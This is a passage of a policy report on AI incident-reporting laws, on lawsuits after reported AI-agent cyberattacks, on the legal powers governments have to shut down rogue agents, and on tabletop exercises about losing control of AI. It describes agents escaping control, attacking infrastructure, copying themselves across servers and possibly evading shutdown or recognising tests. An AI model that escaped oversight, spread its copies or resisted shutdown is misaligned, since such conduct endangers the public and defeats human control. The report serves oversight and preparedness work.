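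The 15-day deadline also runs from the discovery of an incident, not from the incident itself, according to the text of the law on CounselStack. Even if the break-in that Anthropic overlooked for seven months had met the definition, the company would have had another 15 days to report it after finding it. A short deadline is therefore of little use unless companies also have a duty to look for incidents.

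The rules for sharing reports are another weak point. California may pass them to its own legislature and agencies and to the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to California in June, Australia might still not have heard about it. The reports are also exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without names, which should at least show how many reports it receives.

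The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider, and includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights, which companies must report within five days. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, which is much harder to treat as a business cost than $1 million. But a company might argue that the Act does not apply to a model it has not put on the European market, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased.

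Most cyber reporting laws put the duty to report on the victim. Under CIRCIA, for example, a power company would have to report an intrusion, but the developer whose agent broke in would not. CIRCIA's reporting rule is not yet in force. CISA sent it to the White House for review on 1 October, and it was still there in mid-November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* lists other reporting deadlines, such as 72 hours for defence contractors with security clearance and four days for publicly listed companies. All of these duties depend on the victim noticing the intrusion.

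*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a far lower threshold for reporting. Before releasing a model, each developer would write a "national security case" arguing that the model is safe to deploy. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to the government within 24 hours of discovering it. If the case claimed that agents could not reach the internet, an agent that reached it would be reportable even if it did nothing there. This approach would catch failures before they caused harm, but it would also produce many reports, and developers might respond by making fewer claims.

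### The responses in California, Australia and Britain

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The suit's two claims unsurprisingly rest on more general law than SB 53, which fits the July attack poorly. One alleges unfair competition, partly by saying that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety. The other alleges a public nuisance, which is a harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

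The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports Bonta's central argument, that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents were getting out, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. That may be true, but it is a weak defence against a charge of foreseeability, since a careful tester would plan for a known problem. OpenAI could argue more persuasively that agents had never before organised an attack on this scale. No court has ruled on these arguments.

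IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court might count violations differently. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says the state also wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and to make it give up any profits from the conduct, orders that would matter much more than the penalties.

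The suit may also produce better evidence than METR's investigation did, because the state can demand records and question staff under oath. But the process could take years, and a settlement might keep much of the evidence private.

The Californian complaint includes access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June, which presumably refers to the Medicare breach. Australia's data breach rules mainly bind the organisation that holds the data, which could not report a breach it did not know about. By November the Australian government was planning a crackdown on AI, according to Information Age. A useful first step would be to require any company that sells AI in Australia to notify victims there within a few days of discovering what its agent had done. This would be easier to enforce against an American company than it might seem, because the company would risk losing its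 Australian customers.

Britain has so far changed its institutions more than its law. AISI tightened its testing after the July incident, and Burnham set up a Cabinet committee and called for international standards. Ministers have not created the regulator that the select committee proposed. The 72-hour rule for cloud companies and essential services covers incidents that affect those services, so it probably would not apply to a developer whose agent attacked somebody else. For now, the government relies on companies to report such incidents and provide access to their models voluntarily.

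In the US Congress, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September for a five-member board that would investigate major cyber incidents and new risks from AI but would not regulate. A separate Senate bill would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. Markey's board would address the weakness of investigations that depend on a company's invitation if it could compel companies to hand over their records.

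### Who could order a shutdown

Suppose the agent that attacked the Ohio hospital turns out to have copies on 40 servers in five countries. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI would lead the US investigation of a significant cyber incident and CISA would help the victims. British ministers would probably meet in COBR, the government's emergency committee, with one department in the lead. Neither country appears to have published a plan that says who would lead the response to an agent that was spreading but had not yet attacked anyone.

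The powers to act exist mostly in pieces, and governments created nearly all of them for other purposes.

| Action | Example of an existing power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a data centre | Australian ministers can authorise directions to owners of critical infrastructure, including some data centres | Requires a serious cyber incident and a threat to the national interest |
| Seize servers or delete software | US courts can issue warrants to search computers remotely | Requires evidence of a crime and a technical way in |
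| Freeze funds | Courts can order exchanges to hold a customer's coins | Does not reach bitcoin in an unhosted wallet |
| Withdraw a model | The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one | Does not reach copies that people have already downloaded |

Australia has unusually broad power over infrastructure. If an owner is unwilling or unable to act, the Australian Signals Directorate can do the work itself as a last resort. British ministers could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to confiscate property and prohibit activities. The regulations would lapse after 30 days, or within about a week if Parliament did not approve them. No government has used this part of the Act, so nobody knows how quickly or precisely lawyers could draft an order to turn off a data centre.

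The FBI's operation against the malware PlugX is a better precedent for removing software. In January 2025 the FBI announced that it had used court warrants to delete PlugX from more than 4,000 American computers. Investigators had learned to send a command, built into PlugX, that made it delete itself. An AI agent probably wouldn't have such a command, and copies could differ from one another. The FBI would also need partners abroad to remove copies from servers outside the US.

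American civil forfeiture law is suited to seizing an AI agent's money because the government brings the case against the money rather than a person, so it can proceed even if nobody knows who the owner is. The government must still link the money to a crime, so it would be hard to stop an agent this way if it had earned its funds legally, even if its existence caused widespread alarm.

The quickest help would probably come from companies. A developer can cut off an agent that uses its closed model within minutes, and a cloud company can isolate a server under its ordinary contract. A government's formal powers matter when a company refuses, when nobody is sure which company is involved, or when a company fears a lawsuit from customers it disconnects by mistake. A government could address the fear of lawsuits in advance by promising legal protection to companies that follow an emergency request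 in good faith.

Shutting down too much is also a danger. Japan AISI, the counterpart to the British institute, warns in its guide to incident response that responders who cannot see how far an AI incident has spread may suspend far more than they need to. A hospital whose records are on the same cloud service as the agent could suffer more from the response than from the agent. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, thinks that improvising everything in an AI crisis would take too long, and recommends preparing tools for specific situations beforehand. A short list of services that must stay on would be a good start.

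### What exercises have found

CISA ran the US government's first exercise on AI incidents in June 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, with companies including OpenAI and Nvidia. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), the agency did not disclose the scenario, so outsiders cannot tell whether it involved an agent acting on its own.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of an exercise on losing control of AI. It describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible.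 A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan, if China had attacked, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if a rogue agent was responsible. Because the government could hardly do both at once, the players looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

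Players in all four runs wanted to shut down dangerous systems selectively but doubted that the government could. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable, who owned them or how to turn them off without causing more harm. Foreign companies might have made many of the robots. Some players wanted physical off switches, since an agent that controlled a machine could ignore a command sent over the network. In the second half, players also wanted to attack the agent itself. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. The breadth of these ideas suggests that the players had no plan to start from.

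In one run, the players realised that the agent might have compromised the telephone and data networks they would need to coordinate a response. In two runs, they disagreed about whether to ask the public to destroy suspect machines. They wanted a private channel to China set up beforehand, because it would be hard to do during the crisis.

These findings deserve some caution. The participants Smith and colleagues list total 50, of whom 17 were current or former US officials, and 11 of those were in a single run. The other runs mainly show how analysts think officials should respond. The researchers also slightly changed the scenario and the options between runs. But players in the all-official run raised the same shutdown problem as the analysts, which makes that finding more believable.

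*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a later series, with more officials and a less unusual crisis, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with AISI and the Canadian institute Mila. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members responding to large-scale cyberattacks by criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had publicly backed. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost most of its leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

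The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed on a threshold. Somani and colleagues had found the same gap a year earlier in developers' own safety rules, which set no clear point at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The officials also had no independent way to judge the model, so they had to rely on its developer. Acting against that developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. A technical plan would easily miss this last problem, which any government that promotes a national AI company could face.

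FlowGPT was a case of misuse, so the sessions are less informative about an agent that no criminal is directing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation closer to that problem, in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, and the think tank CIGI co-hosted a full-day exercise. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes the findings as preliminary but urges governments to start work immediately on the hardest scenarios.

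RAND's series of exercises has grown to 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven. Each run lasts two hours, which works out to about 13 players per run. Repeating a scenario with different people helps to show whether a gap is real or just one group's worry. But a two-hour session only gives players enough time to find out that no plan exists, not to try one out.

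### What only a real event would show

Discussion exercises are good for finding gaps in authority. If a player asks who can turn off a data centre and nobody at the table knows, the gap is probably real. These exercises are a poor way to measure speed, because a player can say "we contact the cloud companies" in seconds, while actually doing so might involve finding the right company, reaching someone senior at three in the morning and persuading its lawyers.

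Governments could test some of these steps. With a cloud company's consent, officials could place a harmless program on several rented servers, report it through the normal channels and time how long the company took to isolate every copy. They could run a similar test with a small sum in a stablecoin, to see how quickly the issuer would respond to a request that did not involve billions of dollars. The staff who received the requests should not know about the test in advance, but someone senior would need to know in case the staff shut down the wrong customer.

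Such drills would still leave out the agent's reaction. In July, AISI isolated machines within an hour of an alert, but it owned the machines and the agent was not trying to survive. An agent with copies elsewhere might move them once the first server went offline, or it might do nothing because nobody had given it a reason to keep running. Evaluators could study this on a cyber range, although the model might recognise the test.

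Exercises also tend to tell players what caused the crisis, which is the fact responders would most want to know. In Robot Insurgency, players learned from a briefing after a week that AI agents were responsible. In a real crisis, the evidence might support several explanations for months, and each agency might prefer an explanation that made another agency responsible for the response. Ministers would have to decide whether to cut off thousands of paying customers on evidence that could be wrong. Players can describe how they would make that decision without having to face the customers afterwards.
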